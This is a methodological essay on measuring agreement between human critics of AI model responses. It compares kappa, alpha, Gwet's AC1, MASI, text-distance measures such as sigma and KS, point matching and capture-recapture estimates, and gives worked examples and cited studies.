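Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, devised a distance for comparing sets of codes. It starts with the number of codes the two sets share, divided by the number of distinct codes in the two sets combined. It multiplies this ratio by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one set contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but each has a code the other lacks, and by 0 if they share nothing. The MASI distance is 1 minus the result.

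| First coder | Second coder | Shared codes / all codes | Multiplier | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tone | tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tone | tone, excess length | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| tone, sourcing | tone, excess length | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.89 |
| tone | excess length | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These distances, or a distance between whole texts, can replace the ordinal ones in alpha. MASI's multiplier penalizes a coder who applied only some of the other's codes less than one who applied different codes, which suits critiques well. The multiplier's exact values are a convention, though, and Artstein and Poesio warn that alpha is hard to interpret here because different distances between sets give different alphas for the same data. Krippendorff has his own version of alpha for items with several codes, with software on the Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page.

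A simpler alternative is to treat each code as a separate yes-or-no question and report a coefficient for each. This takes more space, but it shows which codes have low agreement. MASI is most useful when a developer needs one figure for the whole set of codes.

### The problem of rare codes

The two coders then decide whether each of the 100 critiques alleges a safety problem. They both say yes to 2 and both say no to 90. Each coder says yes to 4 critiques that the other says no to.

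| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First coder: no | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The table below compares the results with those for factual errors. It includes AC1, a coefficient that Kilem Gwet designed for lopsided data like these. Positive agreement is the share of all yes codes that the other coder matched. It equals twice the number of cases where both coders said yes, divided by the total number of yeses from both coders, which is 4 / 12 for safety problems. Negative agreement is the same calculation for the noes.

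| | Alleges a factual error | Alleges a safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Positive agreement | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Negative agreement | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Kappa, alpha and AC1 have almost identical values for factual errors, but for safety problems a developer could correctly report anything from 0.29 to 0.92, depending on which statistic it used.

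The gap comes entirely from the estimate of chance agreement. Each coder says no to 94% of critiques, so if they answered independently, both would say no to 88.4% and both would say yes to 0.4%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.887, which leaves only 0.113 for agreement beyond chance, and the eight disagreements account for most of that.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, rejects this way of calculating chance agreement. He argues that two coders can agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing, and that coders guess on only some items. When someone guesses between two codes, the coders agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the codes. If *p* is the pooled share of yes codes, his estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when half the codes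 are yes and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Multiplying by one half gives an expected chance agreement of 2*p*(1 − *p*). With *q* codes, it is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the codes, divided by *q* − 1. For the safety code, expected chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, and Gwet's coefficient, AC1, is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.

When the codes are yes and no and both coders say yes at the same rate, the expected agreement for AC1 is exactly 1 minus the expected agreement for kappa. Both are 0.5 when yes and no are equally common. As yes becomes rarer, expected agreement rises towards 1 for kappa and falls towards 0 for AC1.

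Gwet's case against kappa rests partly on an example in which two raters classified 125 people as positive or negative. The raters agreed on 94.4% of them, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet considers reliability here obviously high. However, the raters classified seven people as negative between them and never chose the same person, so the data contain no sign that they could recognise a negative case. For lopsided data in general, Artstein and Poesio likewise hold that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, which agreement on the common category does not test. They also show that kappa for a rare code is close to the share of one coder's uses of the code that the other coder confirms. In the safety data, that share is 2 / 6, or 0.33, and kappa is 0.29.

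Gwet also ran simulations in which 95% of the items were truly positive. Two raters guessed on 5% of items and classified the rest correctly. Kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, as Gwet defines it, while AC1 was within 1%. This is good evidence for AC1 if coders behave like the simulated raters, who guessed by tossing a fair coin. But a tired coder looking for safety problems is much more likely to answer "no" every time. Suppose the first coder does that without opening any critiques, and the second coder still answers "yes" for six. They agree on 94% of critiques. Kappa is 0, but AC1 is 0.94, which is higher than when both coders did the work.

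A better argument for Gwet's position is that kappa changes with how common a problem is, even if the coders' skill does not. If two coders are each right 95% of the time, whatever the true answer, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 90.5% of critiques in any dataset. By Gwet's formulas, kappa is 0.81 if half the critiques allege a safety problem and 0.45 if only 5% do. A developer who saw these values for two different codes might rewrite the rule for the lower-scoring one even though it was clear.

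But the lower kappa is a good reason to be cautious about using the positive codes. Of 1,000 critiques, 50 would allege a safety problem, and each coder would correctly flag about 48 of them. Each would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 950, or about 48 more, so half of the flags would be wrong. Kappa is therefore a poor guide to how well coders understand a rule when codes differ in frequency, but a reasonable guide to whether their flags on a rare code can be trusted.

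When the rare code matters most, the developer should publish all four counts and report positive agreement first. Alpha should be reported with it, because positive agreement isn't corrected for chance. The lack of correction hardly matters for the safety code, where random coding at the same rates would give 0.06, but it matters for factual errors, where random coding would give 0.55. Adding AC1 does little harm, but it should never replace these figures. The developer should also report results for each code separately, because, as Artstein warns, a coefficient for a whole dataset can mask differences within it. Coders can have a good overall alpha for eight types of flaw and still fail to agree on the rarest.

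The disagreement also affects how many critiques reach the safety team. The team sees 2 if the developer sends only critiques that both coders flag, and 10 if one flag is enough. Having a third person read the 8 disputed critiques would take a few minutes and would be more useful than debating which coefficient to report.

### Where the usual thresholds come from

Many papers describe a kappa as "moderate" or "substantial". The words come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

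| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing a single example. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, diagnosed multiple sclerosis from the same records. The neurologists chose the same one of four diagnoses for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients, which gives a kappa of 0.21, just high enough to count as "fair". The label does not show the most useful fact in the data, which is that the Winnipeg neurologist considered 84 of the patients certain cases and the New Orleans neurologist only 44.

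The stricter thresholds of 0.667 and 0.80 come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, where he allowed tentative conclusions between the two. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 to a remark that correlations between hand-coded variables in that field tended not to be significant when the variables' reliability was below that level. Jean Carletta recommended the same limits to computational linguists in 1996, and they became a standard for data intended for training models, which Krippendorff had not been writing about. He later called even 0.80 a fairly low standard.

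Reidsma and Carletta tested whether an agreement threshold of 0.80 is meaningful for training data. They simulated 3,000 items, each with a feature, a true label from a set of five, and an observed label from an imperfect coder. They trained a small neural network on the observed labels of 2,000 items and scored its predictions for the other 1,000 against the observed labels and, separately, the true labels. They repeated this for 200 levels of coder error and eight strengths of the relationship between feature and label.

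When the coder's errors were random, the network tolerated very low kappas. It even scored higher against the true labels than against the observed ones, because some of its apparent mistakes were the coder's. When the coder instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score against the observed labels was too high because the test data had the same bias. This problem began only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the relationship between feature and label was very strong, but could occur above 0.80 when the relationship was weak.

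Depending on the coders' errors, a kappa of 0.50 may therefore be good enough for training while a kappa of 0.85 may not be. The simulation covers only one feature and one kind of bias at a time, so its turning points shouldn't become new thresholds for critiques. The general point still seems secure, because a model can't distinguish a coder's consistent habit from a real pattern.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreements contain a pattern that a model could learn. The two labels on a disputed item can never match, so they are never fully independent, and the test has to account for this. The test is useless for a yes-or-no code, because one coder's yes always means the other's no. For such a code, the developer has to compare the number of items that each coder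 alone marked yes, such as the 20 and 10 for factual errors.

Agreement still matters for training data. Artstein and Poesio reply that reliability studies are meant to show that the labels capture something real, which a model's ability to learn the labels can't show. A developer needs evidence on both whether the labels capture something real and whether a model can learn them, and meeting a threshold for kappa is at best weak evidence of the first.

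### Confidence intervals and sample size

The kappa of 0.40 for factual errors comes from 100 critiques, and another 100 would give a different figure. The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate this uncertainty. A program draws 100 critiques at random from the original 100, keeping both coders' codes with each critique and returning it before the next draw, so some critiques appear more than once and others not at all. The program computes the coefficient for the new sample, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The free software *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) does this for alpha, including for data with missing codes and custom distances.

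If the data include several critiques of each response, the program should draw whole responses with all their critiques. Critiques of the same response tend to be easy or hard to code for the same reasons, so 300 critiques of 60 responses contain less information than 300 critiques of 300 responses. Drawing critiques one by one would make the interval too narrow.

A standard formula for large samples gives intervals similar to the bootstrap's when codes are common. For factual errors, its 95% interval for kappa is 0.22 to 0.58. For safety problems, the interval is −0.07 to 0.65, which spans five of Landis and Koch's six labels. Even this interval is rough because so few critiques were coded yes, and about 13% of bootstrap samples would contain neither of the two critiques that both coders flagged. In Gwet's simulations of lopsided data, the formula for kappa's variance worked well with 100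 items, but with 20 items it gave only about a fifth of the true variance.

An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To estimate kappa to within 0.10, a developer would need about 310 doubly coded critiques for the factual-error code and about 1,280 for the safety code, if the coders kept agreeing at the same rates.

Krippendorff's guidance leads to similar sample sizes for rare codes. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* gives his rule of thumb that each code should be frequent enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. Two coders who each say yes to 6% of critiques agree on a yes by chance 0.36% of the time, so five such agreements take about 1,390 critiques. ATLAS.ti also gives the sample needed to show that alpha is above a chosen minimum, which is 139 for four equally common codes, a minimum of 0.80 and a 5% significance level. That sample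 is enough to test a threshold under favourable conditions, but it would leave a wide confidence interval for a rare code.

A developer can reduce the amount of double coding needed by choosing which critiques to code twice. Suppose one coder reads 5,000 critiques and flags 300 for safety. The second coder then reads all 300, plus 300 drawn at random from the 4,700 unflagged critiques, without knowing which ones the first coder flagged. Each critique in the random group counts as almost 16 critiques when agreement is calculated. At the agreement rates in the example, this would estimate positive agreement to within about 0.08, compared with about 0.14 for 600 critiques drawn entirely at random. Without the random group, the developer would learn nothing about the safety complaints that the first coder missed.

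All of these intervals apply to the same coders working on new critiques. Gwet (2008) points out in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that the usual formulas leave out the uncertainty from the choice of coders. If the developer plans to hire different people for the full dataset, two coders are too few to estimate this uncertainty, however many critiques they read.

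## Comparing whole critiques by distance

A developer can also measure agreement without coding the critiques at all, by putting a distance between whole texts into Krippendorff's alpha. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, set out the general procedure:

1. Choose a distance that is 0 for identical texts and grows as they differ.
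2. Average the distance over pairs of critiques of the same response. This is the observed distance.
3. Average it over pairs of critiques of different responses. This is the expected distance, and it stands in for what critics would produce by chance.
4. Compute alpha = 1 − observed distance / expected distance.

One simple distance is 1 minus the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. Critics A and B use 64 distinct words between them and share 12, so their distance is 1 − 12/64 = 0.81. The expected distance needs a critique of something else. Here critic D comments on a response about mending a punctured bicycle tyre:

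> The response is mostly helpful. It should say which valve the pump needs, and it does not explain how to find the hole. It is also too long.

| Pair | Words in both | Words in either | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 64 | 0.81 |
| A and C | 13 | 57 | 0.77 |
| B and C | 13 | 63 | 0.79 |
| A and D | 9 | 49 | 0.82 |
| B and D | 10 | 54 | 0.81 |
| C and D | 14 | 44 | 0.68 |

The observed distance is 0.79, the average of the first three rows. The expected distance is 0.77, the average of the last three. Alpha is therefore −0.03, which would mean that the people who read about rice agree with each other slightly less than they agree with someone who read about bicycles.

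Four critiques are far too few for a real estimate, but more data wouldn't fix the main problem, which is that shared wording can make critiques look close even when they make different points. B and C share no points, yet they come out closer than A and B, which both object to the storage time. Nearly all the words B and C share are ones like "the", "should" and "not". C and D are the closest pair because both contain "mostly helpful", "it should" and "too long".

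### What each kind of distance captures

Word-overlap distances work well for finding copied text but poorly for most other tasks. They include the share of words that two texts have in common; Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other; and BLEU and GLEU, which count the runs of words that two translations have in common.

The table below gives the share-of-words distance between paired comments from two sets of instructions for judging similarity. The instructions in *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) are for instructors' feedback on student essays, and those in *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) are for peer reviews in machine learning. DPO, ViewCrafter and MVSplat360 are existing machine learning methods.

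| First comment | Second comment | Same criticism? | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many repeated words. | Try to broaden the vocabulary used. | yes | 1.00 |
| No comparison with DPO | Why is DPO not among the baselines? | yes | 0.90 |
| This paragraph is great! | This paragraph is a little choppy | no | 0.57 |
| No comparison with ViewCrafter | No comparison with MVSplat360 | no | 0.40 |

The two pairs of critiques that make the same criticism are further apart than the two pairs that make different criticisms. An author responding to the last pair would run two separate experiments.

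Embedding distances handle paraphrase much better. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The distance is 1 minus this similarity. BERTScore, a related measure, embeds each word in its context and pairs it with the closest word in the other text. Either method may match A's "fridge" with B's "refrigerator".

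Embeddings mostly reflect topic. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example of "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work", which are likely to score as similar. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that researchers' definitions of semantic similarity also neglect negation, because their scales give high scores mainly for a shared topic. If one critic writes that the storage time is safe and another writes that it is not, the embeddings of their critiques may well be close together, so the critics appear to agree. A single embedding also blends everything in a critique, so one shared complaint out of four has little effect on the result.

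The third option is to have a language model score the similarity of the two texts according to written instructions. If the scores run from 0 to 4, the distance is 1 minus a quarter of the score. The model can recognise that "great" and "choppy" conflict, and it can follow a rule to treat two missing experiments as separate criticisms.

Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues compared all three kinds of distance with human judgement. Two graduate students scored 120 pairs of comments from 0 to 4, and the researchers correlated the average of their scores with each automatic measure:

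| Measure | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU, chrF) | below 0.1 |
| BERTScore and two small embedding models | below 0.3 |
| Best embedding model | 0.67 |
| Model judges | 0.60 to 0.81 |

The embedding model reached 0.67 only after the researchers put a phrase describing the kind of text before each comment. The two students' scores correlated with each other at 0.76. The average of two people's scores is a less noisy target than one person's, so this comparison doesn't show that the best judge is more accurate than a person. Each comment also made only one point, so all these methods would probably do worse on whole critiques.

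Model judges also complicate alpha, because the expected distance requires comparing critiques of different responses, while the SEFORA instructions tell the judge to assume that both comments concern the same paragraph. The judge might then treat "too long" about a response on rice and "too long" about a response on tyres as equivalent. That is arguably right, since two critics could by chance make a complaint that fits almost any response, but it would clearly be wrong to treat two critiques saying "the number is incorrect" as equivalent when they refer to different numbers. The instructions need a rule for comparing critiques of different responses.

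Three critiques of each of 500 responses give 1,500 pairs of critiques about the same response and over 1.1 million pairs about different responses. A random sample of a few thousand pairs about different responses is enough to estimate their average distance, which keeps the work manageable.

### Sigma and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure

A low alpha may come from the critics or from a poor distance function, and alpha alone isn't enough to tell which. Braylan and colleagues attribute this to alpha's use of averages. Suppose the average distance is 0.6 within responses (observed) and 0.9 across responses (expected), so that alpha is 0.33. At least two different patterns could produce these averages. In one, the distances within responses are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.0 and those across responses from 0.8 to 1.0, so a quarter of the pairs within responses are no closer than pairs across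 them. In the other, the distances within responses all lie between 0.55 and 0.65 and those across responses between 0.85 and 0.95, so every pair within a response is closer than any pair across responses.

Braylan and colleagues constructed two datasets with this property. Both had an alpha of 0.33, but the researchers' measure, sigma, was 0.26 for one and 0.98 for the other. For critiques, sigma is the share of pairs of critiques of the same response that are closer together than a cut-off distance. The cut-off is the distance that only 5% of pairs of critiques of different responses fall below. (The researchers smooth the distribution of distances across responses before finding the cut-off, and they allow percentages other than 5% if everyone uses the same one.) They interpret sigma as a lower bound on how much of the data differs from chance, because two careful annotators can still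 produce texts that are far apart.

Their second measure, KS, comes from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for whether two samples have the same distribution. KS is the largest amount, over all possible distances, by which the share of pairs within responses at or below that distance exceeds the share of pairs across responses. If 60% of pairs within responses and 5% of pairs across them are closer than 0.70, sigma is 0.60 and KS is at least 0.55. If the shares at 0.78 are 85% and 20%, KS is at least 0.65.

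The paper also describes KS as 1 minus the test's p-value, which is a different quantity. With thousands of pairs, 1 minus the p-value would be almost exactly 1 for nearly any distance. The published values go as low as 0.39, so they appear to be the largest difference.

Braylan and colleagues recommend using KS to choose a distance, then reporting sigma for that distance. They tested both measures on seven tasks: scoring headlines for six emotions, translating sentences, drawing boxes around objects in images, marking names in news articles, placing keypoints on images, parsing sentences and ranking lists. The keypoints, parses and rankings were simulated. For the translation task, 70 people produced 2,490 English translations of 250 Japanese sentences.

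| Distance between translations | Alpha | KS | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| BLEU | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GLEU | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Alpha ranges from 0.17 to 0.45 for the same translations depending on the distance used, so applying a fixed threshold such as 0.667 to text distances makes little sense. Alpha also ranks Levenshtein distance, which ignores meaning, above two measures designed for translation. KS and sigma put the four distances in the order that translation researchers would expect. For the boxes, alpha similarly ranks a crude distance between corners above measures of how much two boxes overlap.

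This is reasonable evidence for KS, though somewhat circular. The test was whether KS ranked distances as specialists already did, and nobody had an independent measure of how well the translators agreed. The case for sigma is weaker. It is easier to explain than alpha, but it ranged from 0.54 to 0.90 depending on the distance, so a sigma reported without its distance is hard to interpret. Sigma can also be too low when answers to different items are similar. For the emotion scores it was at most 0.16, partly because scores for different headlines were often close. Sigma would have the same problem with critiques if many critics wrote only "No issues".

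Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, accept half of the proposal for image annotations. They use KS to choose a distance but call abandoning alpha an "over-correction". Their method first matches the boxes that different annotators drew around the same object, then computes ordinary alpha on the labels. They argue that alpha regains its usual meaning once the objects are matched. This is a better argument than their other one, that alpha can be computed with missing data, because sigma can also be computed from whatever pairs are available. The equivalent for critiques would be to match individual points before computing agreement.

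Braylan and colleagues tested translations, not critiques. People who translate the same sentence are trying to say the same thing, so a large distance between their versions suggests a mistake. But two critics of the same response can both be right while making entirely different points. Critiques can also be close whether or not they agree, since everyone who criticises the rice response is likely to mention rice.

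### Choosing the baseline

Some studies report text similarity with no baseline. In *IMPACTeen*, Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to read scenes in which someone tries to influence a teenager and to describe the person's intentions, the possible consequences and the teenager's reaction. Answers about the same scene had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92. When the annotators rated how serious the consequences were, their weighted kappa was only 0.14, even though the similarity of their answers looks like near-perfect agreement.

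The two figures concern different questions, so they don't strictly conflict, but there are other reasons to distrust the high one. The same answers describing consequences had a similarity of 0.88 in the original Polish and 0.92 in an English machine translation, which the researchers scored with a different embedding model.

The baseline similarity between unrelated critiques can be almost as high as the score being evaluated. *TreeReview* (2025) compared model-written reviews of scientific papers with human ones and obtained a BERTScore of about 85 out of 100. Pairing the model's reviews with human reviews of a different paper lowered the score by only 1.8 to 2.6 points. With these figures, a similarity of 0.85 corresponds to an alpha of about 0.15 at most.

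A developer who does use a baseline still has to decide which critiques to draw it from. Suppose the average distance between critiques of the same response is 0.55:

| Source of the expected distance | Expected distance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques of responses to other prompts | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Critiques of other responses to the same prompt | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Critiques of unrelated prompts are far apart mainly because their topics differ. Against that baseline, agreement looks high when critics are all writing about rice, because they share a topic. The second baseline removes the effect of the shared topic and leaves whatever is specific to the response, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

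However, the second baseline can make agreement look too low. Two responses to the same prompt often have the same flaws, especially if the same model wrote both. If both omit the advice on quick cooling, critics will mention the omission for both, and this genuine agreement reduces the expected distance. With two nearly identical responses, alpha would be close to 0 however well the critics agreed. It is therefore best to report both figures and to draw the second baseline from responses that clearly differ. The two critiques in each pair should also come from different critics, since a critic who comments on both responses will probably reuse favourite phrases.

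For real critiques such as peer reviews, alpha depends on the choice of baseline. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, embedded human reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR. The average cosine similarity was 0.811 for reviews of the same paper and 0.470 for reviews of different papers, which gives an alpha of 1 − 0.189 / 0.530 = 0.64. That baseline includes papers on all kinds of subjects. If it included only papers on closely related subjects, and their reviews had an average similarity of 0.60, alpha would fall to 0.53. Each ICLR review also contains a summary of the paper, which isn't criticism but must account for part of the similarity.

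Baumann and colleagues also had AI models review the same papers. The AI reviews of a given paper were more alike than the human ones, with a similarity of 0.882. Reviews of different papers by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were also alike, at 0.646. Alpha is 0.78 against the human baseline and about 0.67 against GPT-5.1's own, which is barely above the alpha for human reviews. The second calculation is rough because the 0.882 isn't specific to GPT-5.1. The human baseline is better for measuring how repetitive the AI reviews are, since stock phrases are part of the repetition, while GPT-5.1's own is better for measuring how much the reviews respond to the particular paper.

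### Where whole-text distance helps and where it fails

Even with a good baseline, whole-text distance can't show that two critics found the same flaw. Gusev measured both similarity and shared criticisms in ICLR reviews. The similarity score has the same form as alpha, with reviews of different papers in the same research area as the baseline. It barely changed between the 2026 and 2027 conferences, from 0.65 to 0.66, while the overlap between two reviewers' criticisms rose from 12.0% to 21.3%. Between 2020 and 2024, similarity rose while overlap fell from 10.5% to 8.9%.

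The exact overlap figures are uncertain because a language model listed the criticisms and grouped those about the same problem, and no person checked the grouping. The rise in overlap from 2026 to 2027 is better supported, because Gusev repeated the analysis on a smaller sample with three other models and found the rise with each.

Distance is much more useful for screening for copied text. If two critiques of the same response are almost identical, one critic may have copied from the other, or both may have pasted in text from the same AI model. Word overlap is the best distance for this because copying preserves wording.

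Comparing each critic's critiques with one another helps to find careless critics, because someone who writes nearly the same critique of every response will have unusually small distances between their critiques. Baumann and colleagues found that the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in a reviewer model's comments on 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrase in the real ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. A critique that is closer to critiques of other prompts than to other critiques of the same response may be misplaced, perhaps because the critic pasted it into the wrong form.

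A developer should read the flagged critiques before removing any. A critique can be far from the others because the critic was careless or because they noticed something everyone else missed, as C did with the citation. Braylan and colleagues similarly consider a low sigma a reason to investigate, but not necessarily to discard data.

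## Matching the criticisms of different critics

To learn whether two critics found the same flaws, a developer has to compare their critiques point by point. Coders divide each critique into points and drop repeats. They then pair each point in one critique with each point in the other and decide whether the two are about the same alleged flaw. Critic A's three points and critic B's two make six pairs, and only the pair about how long the rice keeps matches. The developer then uses the number of matches to calculate a measure of overlap.

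Precision and recall treat one critique as the reference. If the reference is A's critique, B's precision is the share of B's points that A also makes (1/2), and B's recall is the share of A's points that B also makes (1/3). If the reference is B's critique, the two figures swap. The terms come from tasks with an answer key, but A's critique isn't an answer key, so a precision of 1/2 doesn't mean that half of B's points are wrong.

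Three other measures treat both critics alike:

| | Formula | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared points | | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| F1 | 2 × shared points / total points in the two critiques | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Jaccard index | shared points / distinct points in the two critiques | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Overlap coefficient | shared points / points in the shorter critique | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |

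F1 and the Jaccard index always rank pairs of critics in the same order, because the Jaccard index equals F1 / (2 − F1). The overlap coefficient can rank them differently, since extra points in the longer critique don't lower it. A critic who listed 50 complaints, including all five flaws, would have an overlap coefficient of 1 with A, B and C, but a Jaccard index of only 0.04 with B. The overlap coefficient is useful for checking whether the shorter critique adds anything to the longer one. F1 or the Jaccard index is safer for most other purposes. Because each critique has so few points, the developer should also publish the counts.

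Coders also need a rule for points that could match more than one other point. Suppose C had complained separately about the six paragraphs and about a warning that appears twice. A's single complaint about length could match both. Under one-to-one matching, only one of C's complaints counts as matched, which is right if the developer is counting distinct flaws. If the developer only wants to know whether anyone else raised a point, both can count as matched. Kim and colleagues took the second approach in their study of peer review.

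Gusev instead put criticisms into groups, one for each problem, and counted the groups that two reviewers shared. Grouping removes duplicates and works for any number of critics. But it assumes that if one criticism matches a second, and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third. A fourth critic of the rice response might write, "Half of this explains what a fridge is." That could match both A's complaint about length and B's complaint about condescension, although those two don't match each other. Putting all three in one group would count them as the same problem.

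### What counts as the same flaw

The matching rule can change the result more than the choice of formula does. If coders match any two complaints that the same edit would address, A's complaint about length matches B's about tone, because cutting the explanation of refrigerators helps with both. A and B's F1 then rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and B and C's rises from 0 to 0.40. A very strict coder might instead find no match between A and B. B objects to keeping rice for more than a week, while A says only that ten days is far too long, so the coder could decide that they have different limits in mind.

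Most research on matching criticisms comes from usability testing, in which evaluators study how people use a product and list the problems they find. In Hornbæk and Frøkjær's *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), 52 novice evaluators matched the same problem descriptions using one of four techniques. One technique was to match problems that had similar solutions, and another was to prioritise the problems for the application's owner. The techniques produced different numbers of matches and grouped different problems together.

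People can agree on how much two critiques overlap and still disagree about which points they share. In another study, Hornbæk and Frøkjær asked 50 novices to run usability tests and then match the resulting problems, first alone and then in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. The individuals', teams' and experts' matchings gave similar levels of agreement between evaluators, about 40%, but the matchers fundamentally disagreed about which problems were alike. This may not matter to a developer who only wants an average, but a developer who plans to train on the points that two critics share would have got different training data from another matcher.

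Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest dropping the assumption that a correct matching exists. That seems about right for complaints about length and tone, but too pessimistic for complaints about a non-existent citation, which are easy to recognise as the same.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had more encouraging results. Three annotators judged 800 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, and any two of them agreed 89.8% of the time on whether a pair matched. The researchers drew half of the sample from pairs that GPT-4 had called matches, to keep obvious non-matches from inflating this figure. Judging one pair at a time is probably easier than sorting a long list into groups. The annotators were also co-authors, like those in Coyne and colleagues' study, and may have shared unwritten habits.

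Having people match points together doesn't seem to help. In *Problems of consolidating usability problems* (2008), novices who merged their lists jointly were easily persuaded and merged too freely, which inflated the severity ratings. A later study of 45 novices, *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators* (2020), found no significant difference between merging lists alone and merging them with a partner. Having two people match the points separately is better, and it also lets the developer measure how well they agree.

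### Chance overlap and the length of critiques

Two critics who chose their points at random would still share some of them. If one makes *n*₁ points and the other makes *n*₂, all from the same pool of *N* possible points, they would share *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *N* on average. A makes three points and B makes two, so by chance they would share 3 × 2 / 5 = 1.2 points if the pool contained only the five flaws, and 0.3 if it contained 20 possible points. They actually share one, which is slightly below chance for a pool of five and more than three times chance for a pool of 20.

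For real critiques, the size of the pool is unknown, which also rules out kappa. Lewis and Sauro point out in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* that when two evaluators list the problems they discover, the count of problems that both missed is always zero, because the list includes only discovered problems. For A and B, kappa is −0.50 if the developer counts only the four flaws they raised, −0.15 if the pool also includes the non-existent citation that C pointed out, and 0.32 if there are 20 possible criticisms. Usability researchers therefore use any-two agreement, which is the Jaccard index averaged over all pairs of evaluators.

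Longer critiques overlap more by chance. Two critics who each draw three points at random from a pool of ten share 0.9 points on average, for an F1 of about 0.30. If each draws six, they share 3.6 points and F1 is about 0.60. A developer who asks for six points instead of three could therefore double F1 without the critics getting better at finding flaws. When only one critique gets longer, the effect depends on the formula. With 7 points in one critique and 20 in the other, the Jaccard index can't exceed 0.35, while the overlap coefficient can still reach 1.

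A developer can control for length by comparing equal numbers of points from each critic. When Liang and colleagues measured overlap between human reviewers, they used only as many of the first reviewer's comments as GPT-4 had made on the same paper. They kept the earliest comments, though, and critics often put their main complaints first. In reviews from *Nature* and related journals, GPT-4's comments matched 21.2% of those in the first quarter of a human review but only 16.7% of those in the second. Choosing points at random would avoid favouring the main complaints, but the developer would have to repeat the draw many times and average the results.

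Comparing critiques of different responses shows how much overlap comes from generic complaints. When Liang and colleagues paired GPT-4's reviews with human reviews of other papers in the same journal and field, overlap fell from 30.9% to 0.4%. At ICLR, where papers have more in common, it fell from 39.2% to 3.9%. In Gusev's data, which include several conferences and journals, overlap between reviews of different papers was 0.4% to 1.0%, depending on the model that did the matching.

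These low figures show that the matches aren't just remarks that would fit any paper. They don't show how much two critics of the same paper would agree by chance, which is likely to be more. Two people choosing at random from the possible complaints about the rice response would sometimes both choose the storage time, but neither would choose it for a response about bicycles.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody raised

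Software engineers estimate the number of missed defects with capture-recapture, a method from wildlife biology. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then later catch a second batch. If many animals in the second batch have marks, the population is probably small. In a software inspection, each inspector's list of defects is like a catch, and a defect on both lists is like a recaptured animal. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) gives the basic formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. It estimates the total number of defects as *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of defects on each list and *m* is the number on both.

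This is the formula for chance overlap rearranged. Two critiques alone aren't enough both to estimate the size of the pool and to test whether the critics agree more than chance would predict. A developer can run the test if the size of the pool is already known, or estimate the size by assuming that the critics agree only by chance.

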